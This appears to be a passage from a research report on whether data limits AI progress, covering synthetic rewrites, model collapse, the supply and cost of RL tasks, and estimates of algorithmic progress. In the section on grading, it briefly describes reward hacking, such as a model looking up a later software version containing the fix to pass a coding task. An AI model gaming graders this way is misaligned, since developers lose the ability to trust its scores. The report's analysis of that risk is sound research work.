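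Nobody has tested whether the gain holds for much larger models. Larger rewriters produce better text, which is encouraging. Two other language models compared rewrites of the same documents and chose the 550-million-parameter rewriter's text over SmolLM2's 28% of the time, and the 3-billion-parameter rewriter's 39% of the time. But in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), Tian Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters with up to 16 paraphrases of each document and found that a paraphrase is worth less the larger the model trained on it. They project that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters.

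Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against that projection, since it improved a good deal when trained on rewritten text. But that model also had plenty of natural text, and the model that wrote the rewrites had been trained on far more. Qin and colleagues were asking how much rewriting can add to a fixed body of text, so the 22-billion-parameter run doesn't refute their projection. The projection may still be wrong, since it extends more than tenfold beyond the largest model they trained.

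### Rewriting in commercial datasets

Developers already use rewrites on a large scale. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using rewrites heavily or gaining from them. DatologyAI used its own rewriting method to help produce a 7-trillion-token dataset for Arcee AI's AFM-4.5B. The company sells this curation service, so it has a commercial interest in showing that rewriting works.

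Its most relevant experiment trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Half of the tokens were always the same kind of good web text, and the other half varied. The table gives the average accuracy on the 14 tests.

| The other 10 billion tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same text again | 45.5% |
| New web text | 46.2% |
| Continuations of the text, written by Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% |
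| Summaries of the text, or Cosmopedia's textbooks | about 47% |
| BeyondWeb rewrites | 50.4% |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Maini and colleagues' claim that well-designed synthetic data can break through the limit set by scarce text. Training on the same text twice lowered the score by only 0.7 points compared with training on new text, so the model was barely short of data. Most of the 4.9-point gain from BeyondWeb rewrites must therefore come from something other than filling a shortage. Format is one possible source, because the tests consist of questions and only about 3% of web text is conversational, but raising the share of natural conversation to 50% added less than a point. Rewrites may also pack more information into each token, which would explain why plain summaries help.

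The same caution applies to the continuations as to SmolLM2's rewrites. Training on them worked as well as training on new web text, but Llama 3.1 8B had already trained on trillions of tokens and could add information from that training, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge.

DatologyAI also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb to match the performance it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an older and lightly filtered web dataset. Some of that 7.7-fold speedup comes from better source text, since DatologyAI applied its method to a selected part of DCLM. The speedup was 2.7-fold over Nvidia's rewrites, which also start from selected pages.

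A developer with a fixed amount of good text and plenty of poor text can either reword the good text, which the model will be trained on anyway, or improve the poor text. In one comparison, rewording the good text gave 49.2% and improving the poor text gave 48.6%, a small difference, while using the poor text as it was gave 45.6%. A developer short of good text could therefore also recover some of the web pages that filters discard, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate make up 60% to 90% of the web.

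### Model collapse

Critics of synthetic data often point to model collapse, a gradual loss of quality when each model learns from the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) attributes it mainly to sampling. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes a million documents for its successor. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case neither the successor nor any later model in the chain learns it. Rare content disappears first, and after enough generations the models produce nearly the same output every time. Real models also make errors, which add to the loss from sampling.

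In one experiment, researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Each new generation of the model was trained on text that the previous one had written. When they kept none of the original articles, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 20 to 28, so the loss rose by about 0.34. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original articles in each generation, the damage was minor.

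Developers have no reason to throw the original text away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained chains of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories. The loss rose from one generation to the next when new synthetic stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

They explained the difference with a chain of simple linear models, whose error they could calculate exactly. If synthetic data replaces the old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If synthetic data is added to the old data, generation i contributes error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded. If a developer discards the original data but generates ever larger synthetic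 datasets, generation i contributes error in proportion to 1/i, and the total grows slowly but without limit.

A model's error can grow even when it is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that image models got slowly worse even when data accumulated, and that generated faces lost details such as glasses. Their test on children's stories was also lenient, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), researchers have since proved that keeping any fixed share of real data in each generation's training data limits how far the models can drift.

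The most pessimistic result is a proof of "strong model collapse", which *Context Collapse* (2026) describes as showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The law of Roberts and colleagues may reconcile this with the experiments in which a third of the data was synthetic and the loss fell. If the test text is exactly like the natural training text, E(R) is lowest when R is zero, so any share of rewrites leaves an error that more data can't remove. In their experiments, the best share was zero at every budget for Wikipedia and two collections of ordinary web pages. Rewrites helped on text that the training corpus covered badly, or once the natural text was running out.

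Model collapse is therefore a weak objection to training on AI rewrites that a developer deliberately makes, labels and mixes with the originals. The risk is greater when AI text enters a dataset unnoticed, and about a quarter of new web pages now contain some. Roberts and colleagues dropped every web page collected in 2023 or later to avoid this. A developer who does the same also loses the human writing on those pages.

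### What rewriting cannot supply

A model trained only on a fixed body of text can restate a fact from it in several forms, which may make the fact easier to learn, but the model has no source for information the text doesn't contain. Anything new in a model's rewrite either comes from other data the model was trained on or is made up.

Roberts and colleagues print a rewrite in which SmolLM2 added a date that is not in the original document. In the original, the leaders of five African states prepared the plan for a development partnership called NEPAD, which a summit formally adopted in July 2001. The rewrite adds that they created it in 1999. The text doesn't show whether that date came from SmolLM2's training data or was made up, and a model trained on the rewrite learns it either way. Some of the other printed rewrites contain arithmetic mistakes and invented details, and one contradicts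 its source on a point of biology. Roberts and colleagues chose the examples by hand and did not measure how often such errors occur.

Rewrites help least on tests of knowledge. In the runs at 10²² FLOP, a mixture with 32% rewrites cut the loss on code by 44% but raised accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions by only 0.3 points, and training on rewrites alone lowered that accuracy by 2.5 points. When natural text was scarce, mixtures with rewrites had a lower loss on mathematics and code than natural text alone at every budget. On question answering, natural text alone was better for the 3-billion-parameter model up to a budget of six passes, and for the 550-million-parameter model at all but one of the eight budgets. A small rewriter with little text to learn from probably garbles facts more often than it clarifies them.

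In a forecast, rewriting existing text multiplies the stock of text by a modest factor and slightly increases the compute needed. That factor applies only to knowledge and skills that people have already written down. Rewriting can't teach a model the result of an experiment that nobody has run, or a trade that people learn by doing and seldom write about. A model's own output can teach it something new only if something outside the model checks it, as when a computer runs the code it has written. In that case, the supply of tasks with reliable checks matters more than the supply of text.

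## Is training by trial and error limited by tasks or by compute?

Reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error, needs both tasks and compute, and tasks are currently scarcer. More compute allows more attempts at each task, but repeating the same tasks brings less and less improvement. Language models have begun to write new tasks for between a few cents and a dollar each, which turns part of the shortage into a small compute cost. Extra compute helps much less with making tasks varied, or with grading results in fields where no program can check them.

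### How a model makes its own training data

In RL, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is usually a program or another model working from a list of criteria. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. In a typical case they describe, the RL environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program, the task is to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

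The model writes the text it learns from, so the stock of human writing doesn't limit how much practice it gets. But it learns by comparing attempts at the same task, and if they all succeed or all fail, there is no difference in outcome to learn from. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. More compute allows more attempts, which can turn up rarer successes. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 12% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. If the task is far beyond the model, extra attempts don't help.

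DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used compute to generate all its experience of the board game Go. It started in 2017 with the rules and no human games. After 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The rules determine every position and who has won, so generating another game takes only compute. The opponent also improves along with the player, so the difficulty stays right without anyone adjusting it.

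Some games remain hard even when practice data is unlimited. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), an agent trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP on the survival game Craftax set a record score of only 54.0%.

Software, research and office work have no rules that generate problems and determine the results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, with language models, whose developers must rely on problem sets that people compiled.

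### How many tasks a large run needs

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Suppose a developer has 10,000 tasks, and a model with 10¹¹ active parameters makes 100 attempts at each task, using 50,000 tokens per attempt.

1. The model generates 10,000 × 100 × 50,000 = 5 × 10¹⁰ tokens.
2. Each token takes 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
3. The run takes 4 × 10²² FLOP, or less than 0.01% of what the largest pretraining runs may now use.

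Using 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2,500 times as much practice, which means 25 million tasks of this kind at 100 attempts each, or 250,000 attempts at each of the 10,000 tasks. If each attempt were ten times as long, or the model ten times as large, 2.5 million tasks at 100 attempts each would use the same compute. Developers can therefore use more compute per task as they move to longer tasks, but the model still gets only one score per attempt.

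### Repeating the same tasks

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to measure what extra RL compute achieves. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. To use more compute, they went through the same problems more times. The share of test problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

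R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With the paper's best method, B was about 2, so three times C_mid gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times C_mid gives 99%. The ceiling was a pass rate of about 61%. Extra compute can't raise it, just as extra compute can't lower the floor on pretraining loss.

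Other changes can raise the ceiling. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts also raised it, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. Khatri and colleagues did not compare problem sets of different sizes, so their results don't show how much having too few problems lowers the ceiling.

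Tan and colleagues tested repetition by keeping the total amount of practice fixed and varying the number of different problems. Using a twenty-fifth of the problems 25 times gave about the same result as using the full set once. When they used a hundredth of the problems 100 times, the models overfitted. The small number of problems may have contributed to this as much as the repetition did, so a developer with millions of tasks might be able to repeat them more often.

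In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, making 8 or 32 attempts at a problem on each pass gave much the same curve, as long as the total number of attempts per training step was fixed. Over 25 passes, that is 200 to 800 attempts per task, so the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example would need 3 million to 12.5 million tasks. This estimate is rough because both groups worked on mathematics, with attempts much shorter than 50,000 tokens.

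Gains can also level off sooner. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and then continued training to step 350. The mathematics run kept gaining about as much from each doubling of compute, but the mixed run levelled off. By then the mixed run had made only about 54 attempts per problem, in three to four passes through the problems, so repetition is unlikely to be the cause.

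They also found that practice often makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, without widening the range it can solve. After RL, the models usually solved more mathematics problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in equal-sized samples fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Exceptions included a planning task that the original model rarely solved, where the share solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%.

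Reports from the largest runs are mixed. Cheng and colleagues say Meta reported that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose steadily with each doubling of RL steps. But Epoch AI reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, thinks RL scaling is approaching its limits.

### More tasks or more kinds of task

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding attempts, adding tasks within the same environment, and adding environments with new rules. Compute alone adds only attempts. A program that generates puzzles supplies endless tasks, but they are all of the same kind. In *RLVE* (2025), each environment could generate unlimited problems, yet models trained on more environments did better on 50 unfamiliar ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 25,000 real programming problems with 20,000 synthetic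 ones spread over four environments. Training on the smaller but more varied synthetic set led to better results on mathematics, which neither set covered.

The most detailed measurements come from Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. The Apple team had a model write 64 simulated apps, such as shops and calendars, and 458,752 tasks. Each app had its own database, and the median app had 144 functions. The team trained 849 models on different selections and predicted the test score as the product of two factors. The first is a ceiling that rises with the number of apps, the number of databases per task and the amount of irrelevant data in each database. The second is the model's progress towards that ceiling, and this progress depends on the number of tasks per app.

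The fit excluded the runs with the most compute. On those runs, this law had an average error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a law based only on the number of tasks had an error of 0.17. With up to 512 tasks, concentrating them in 8 apps worked best, but from 4,096 tasks, spreading them over 64 apps was clearly better.

The table gives success rates for a 9-billion-parameter model on three outside tests of using software tools.

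| Training tasks | AppWorld | ASTRA-Bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 71.8% | 39.3% |
| 32,768 from 32 apps | 53.0% | 74.2% | 47.5% |
| 32,768 from 64 apps, with more varied data | 56.2% | 75.5% | 49.9% |
| All 458,752, used four times | 77.0% | 76.8% | 53.6% |

More variety with the same number of tasks added between one and three points. Using 14 times as many tasks and four passes added 21 points on AppWorld, so quantity still mattered a lot there, even though both sets came from the same 64 apps. Szot and colleagues trained by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, because RL for every setting would have been too expensive. *RLVE* found that more environments also helped when training with RL.

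Variety in training tasks matters because practice on one kind of work transfers unevenly to others. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics barely improved scores on code and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In preliminary experiments in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), scores on unseen environments fell as scores on the training environments rose. Variety may also help only up to a point, since *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, predicts diminishing returns from merely adding more environments.

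### What tasks cost

Karnofsky expected investment to shift towards data if data became the bottleneck, and a market for tasks has formed. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments. It reported that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

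The next table applies these task prices to the 10²⁶ FLOP run. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the 2023 price in Epoch's interactive model, the compute would cost about $250 million.

| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Cost at $200 each | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| 800 | 3.1 million | $0.6 billion | $6 billion |
| 10,000 | 250,000 | $50 million | $500 million |
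| 250,000 | 10,000 | $2 million | $20 million |

If models attempted each task only as many times as experiments support, people would have to write millions of tasks, which would cost more than the compute. Developers can spread this cost by using the same tasks to train several models.

An estimate from Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, puts the costs of compute and tasks closer together. Its *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* values compute at the price customers pay for a model's output, $15 per million tokens for xAI's Grok 4. Mechanize reported that attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens and expected compute costs per task to grow fivefold within a year. It estimated compute at about $2,400 per task, a figure Barber and Denain cite. That amount would pay for 320 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. Mechanize concludes that cheap, poor tasks waste expensive compute. It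 has an interest in that conclusion, but a developer short of chips does give up revenue when it uses them for training.

Developers still spend much less on RL environments than on compute. The Information, a news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. By comparison, one projection of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2026 was about $19 billion. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks.

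Spending more money does not quickly produce good tasks. Founders told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy and that the hard part was managing them and checking their work. One researcher worried that contractors were secretly using language models to write the tasks. Another said many of the website copies on offer were too buggy to be useful.

### Tasks that models write

If a model can write the tasks, the developer pays for compute instead of expert labour. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes a system that lengthens command-line tasks over repeated rounds. It accepts a new task only if the reference solution passes a hidden check and everything the check requires is in the instructions or files. After 15 rounds, it had produced 37,484 tasks at about 5 cents each.

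The tasks also became much harder. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong Chinese model, solved 90% of the initial tasks within four attempts, but only 2.5% of the final ones. If all the final tasks were equally hard, the model would succeed about once in 160 attempts, which is close to the limit of what is useful for training. RL on the tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter model's scores on three benchmarks by between 4 and 9 percentage points. But some of the tasks were very similar, so the number of tasks overstates their variety.

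*SCALECUA* (2026) produced tasks for operating a computer through its screen, at about $1 each. Its graders ran without errors 94.5% of the time, though a grader that runs could still give the wrong score. The error-free share fell by 32 percentage points when the developers removed a model that reviewed the graders.

At 5 cents to $1 each, 25 million tasks would cost $1.25 million to $25 million. That would add at most 10% to the $250 million compute bill, a compute penalty of 1.1 or less. The estimate assumes that models learn as much from model-written tasks as from expert-written ones, which nobody has shown at this scale.

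A model that writes a task also has to make it solvable, hard enough and possible to grade reliably, according to *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026). Most systems test solvability by running a reference solution. Szot and colleagues kept a task only if the grader rejected the starting state and accepted the state after the reference solution ran. This check removes impossible tasks, but the grader could still accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one that differs from the reference.

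It is harder to guarantee that the tasks are difficult. *AutoGym* (2026) notes that models can generally solve tasks that a model of the same class writes in a single pass. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) therefore trains its model to write tasks, rewarding difficulty and correctness, but describes the model's ability to do this as "far from perfect". Many of its hardest problems still come from human work. It takes coding tasks from public software projects and from the working sessions of employees and outside partners, keeping the sessions that are highly complex or where the model did badly.

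### Hard tasks that are also correct

Benchmarks offer indirect evidence of how scarce good hard tasks are, because their makers usually check them more carefully than training tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs that professional developers screened for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI announced the results of an audit of 138 of these bugs that models often failed to fix. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

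OpenAI examined only tasks that models often failed, so the error rate for the benchmark as a whole may be much lower than 59%. But the failed tasks matter most for training, because developers drop tasks once the model solves them reliably. The remaining tasks are either hard or broken. As models improve, they solve more of the hard tasks but none of the broken ones, so the broken share of the remaining tasks grows. Checking therefore takes more work per useful task, even if the original error rate stays the same.

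Long tasks are scarce even for testing. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, before a model fails it half the time. It said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Evaluators probably face a worse shortage than trainers, because they need tasks that models have not seen, and METR also has to know how long each one takes a person. A training set doesn't need human times and can tolerate a few errors.

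### The compute needed to run an environment

Running an environment also uses compute, which Cotra's training formula leaves out. If the environment takes e times as much compute as running and training the model, the compute penalty is 1 + e. For text and other stored data, e is close to zero. Cotra expected it to stay small in simulated worlds too. Her reasons were that video games and the agents that play them use roughly similar amounts of compute, and that larger agents could still get better at the same games.

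Critics doubted that simulating the environment would add little compute to the evolution anchor, and one reply in the forum discussion estimated how much the environment could use. The animals' brains take about 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second, so the environment could use 4 × 10²⁴ without changing the total much. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about one high-end graphics card for every 10-by-10-metre square.

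Whether that is enough depends on how detailed an environment evolution needs. About 10²¹ tiny animals such as nematode worms are alive at any time. If simulating each one's surroundings took 10¹¹ FLOP per second, simulating the world would take ten million times as much compute as simulating all the brains. The critics also pointed out that the compute needed for simulation may not fall as fast as the compute needed for training algorithms. The dispute makes little difference to the forecast dates, because the evolution anchor already assumes far more compute than the others.

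Today's environments are mostly software and need far less compute. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt of 50,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. Four ordinary processor cores at 4 cents an hour each would cost less than 5 cents for that time. The model's own 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP would cost about 10 cents at the 2023 price, so the penalty would be under 1.5. A task with a large physics simulation could cost much more. If a task needs a real laboratory experiment, more compute can't shorten the wait for its result.

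### Grading without an automatic check

Compute makes up for missing tasks best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, much of programming and routine database work. Even there, the check can be incomplete. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same software tests, and that the tests don't reward the ones with better engineering decisions.

More attempts at each task also give a model more chances to exploit flaws in the grader. The people Barber and Denain heard from consistently named reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, as their main concern. In some coding tasks, for example, a model could look up the later version of the software that contained the fix. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a grader's flaw on each attempt, it has about a 1% chance of finding it in 100 attempts, but will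 almost certainly find it in 250,000. Training then reinforces exploiting the flaw. Developers who repeat tasks more often to save money on new ones therefore need better graders.

In fields such as research strategy, management and design, people often disagree about what a good result is, or learn only years later. A model can grade such work against written criteria, but people have to write the criteria and check that high scores go to good work. How much they have to check depends mostly on how many kinds of work the developer wants to cover. For a system that has to work across the economy, this checking is a separate limit on progress, which a developer can ease by hiring more experts but not by buying more chips.

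## What does AI progress since 2022 show about data limits?

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before, but this is weak evidence about what happens when text runs out, because until late 2025 most of the best models needed only a little more text than GPT-4. The record is better evidence about what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Part of that progress comes from better data, which a forecast can easily count twice.

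### Capability and compute since 2022

Epoch AI tracks capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the change could have come any time between March 2023 and August 2024.

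The evidence for a sudden change is weaker than these figures suggest. The index's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper also found a break in April 2024 and a 1.95-fold speed-up, but on simulated data with no speed-up, its detection procedure still detected one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a different method, fitting several kinds of curve to past results and testing how well each predicted later ones. It found that progress had sped up on the index, on METR's measure of task length and on a set of mathematics tests. The best description had separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

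A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. The measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that other fields may not have gained as much. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that none of the six models it tested on tasks from its own work met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index.

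Training compute for the best models grew much more slowly than capability. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the same period, but those runs did not always produce the best models.

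GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. OpenAI had previously increased compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation. According to Epoch, this changed because post-training, the stages after pretraining, had become a better use of compute. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. From about September 2024, new RL methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training.

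That explains why OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch attributes this to pressure from rivals to release something soon, and to the time and compute that experiments on a large model take. Scaling post-training further would have required either more experiments than OpenAI could run or training data it didn't have. Epoch inferred this from outside OpenAI and had to estimate the compute used for both models.

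Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, which is consistent with its estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But this spending covers all of each company's computing, so it does not show how large any one pretraining run was.

### Did pretraining run short of text?

Since capability kept rising, one could argue that data never held progress back. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes a study for Google DeepMind that looked for bottlenecks to scaling up to 2030 and concluded that developers could probably overcome each of them. The blogger tmychow argues similarly about pretraining in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. tmychow estimated how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute by comparing eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters.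 Meta released them all within eight months in 2024, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, matched or beat the trend.

Others took GPT-4.5 as a sign that pretraining on text had reached diminishing returns. It scored 137.2 on Epoch's index, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier and trained on perhaps a third of the compute or less, scored 141.6. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an earlier, smaller Claude model and saw this as a disaster. If GPT-5 had followed the old trend, its pretraining would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP.

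Developers then put more compute into RL and more money into data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been spending billions on data, including RL environments. On this account, developers spent this money because text had become the limit.

The scaling law predicts diminishing returns even with unlimited text, so they are not evidence of a data shortage. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a dense model trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's compute, reaches a loss of 1.901. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 1.873 if the developer has as much new text as it wants, and to 1.877 if it has no new text and can only train a larger model on the same tokens. The shortage therefore reduces an already small improvement by about a sixth.

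This calculation leaves out the extra harm that scarce text does to large models and the benefit of repeating text. Even so, outsiders who see only benchmark scores would struggle to tell whether GPT-4.5 had run short of text.

A model of that size also probably had enough data. At 20 tokens per parameter, training with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires about 26 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the effective stock of public text. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up that stock between 2026 and 2032, and Epoch AI expected electric power to limit training runs before data did. The rise in capability up to 2025 is therefore what the people forecasting a shortage predicted.

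The evidence of a data shortage is stronger for RL. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months, and thought that the time needed to build environments was one reason they could not go faster. Here, data slowed progress without stopping it. Benchmark results are consistent with this, since models improved fastest in fields where automatically checked tasks are easiest to produce. But those fields are also the easiest to test, so slower progress elsewhere could partly reflect a lack of good benchmarks.

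### How the efficiency multiplier is measured

Growth in effective compute depends partly on the yearly efficiency multiplier, the factor by which one year's improvements in methods cut the compute needed to reach the same score.

Ho and colleagues estimated the multiplier from a simple relation between a model's capability C and its training compute F:

C = k·ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained when compute grows and b stands for the quality of everything else.

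1. They estimated k within three families of Meta's models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because the models in a family share their algorithms and data. The average was 0.168.
2. They then worked out b for the most capable models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Matching that rise with compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much.

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a multiplier of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. The method also cannot separate algorithms from data, because b rises with anything that improves the score for a given amount of compute, such as cleaner text, better exercises or a new optimiser.

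A multiplier measured with plentiful text may also not hold once text is scarce. Suppose one improvement cuts the FLOP needed per token to a quarter, and another lets a model learn as much from one token as it used to from four. With unlimited text, the Chinchilla law gives each a multiplier of 4. The last column shows what each is worth to a developer with 100 times the optimal compute for its text, and therefore about a tenth of the text it would need to use that compute well.

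| Improvement | Multiplier, text plentiful | Multiplier, about a tenth of the best amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the FLOP per token | 4 | 1.5 |
| Four times as much learned per token | 4 | 9 |

Cheaper processing lets the developer train a larger model, but most of the remaining error comes from a lack of text, and a larger model does not reduce that error. The calculation uses each token once. If it allowed repetition, the cheaper processing would be worth more than 1.5, because the developer could also train on the text more times.

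Past efficiency multipliers already include at least one gain that came from using more text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a 3.7-fold efficiency gain to the change from the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla law, which led developers to train smaller models on more tokens. Developers without more tokens cannot make that change, and those who run out of text have to start reversing it.

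### The yearly estimates

Published estimates of the yearly multiplier range from about 2 to 60. Many forecasts rely on the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers only pretraining between 2012 and 2023. A recalculation with more data has since put a much wider interval around its central estimate of about 3.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
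| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most capable models, leaving out distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI (2025) | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 for the following year |
| Epoch AI, one author's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. For each of several levels on another benchmark index, the analysis measures how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell, counting only models that used less compute than any earlier model to reach it. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights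 the analyst chose by judgement was 60-fold.

The catch-up rate is too high for forecasting transformative AI, which depends on reaching new capability levels. A developer can train a smaller model on a stronger model's output, a technique called distillation, and the compute spent on the stronger model doesn't appear in the smaller one's total. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level but doesn't help the leading developer reach a new one. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter also called the figure too high because developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks.

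*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives three lower estimates: compute requirements halving every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a threefold yearly gain inferred from the prices of open models. Their agreement is only limited reassurance, since they measure different things and one is a guess. The eight-month figure may also be too fast. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill argued that the underlying paper wrongly assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and that the true growth could be up to nine times slower.

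### How much of the progress is better data?

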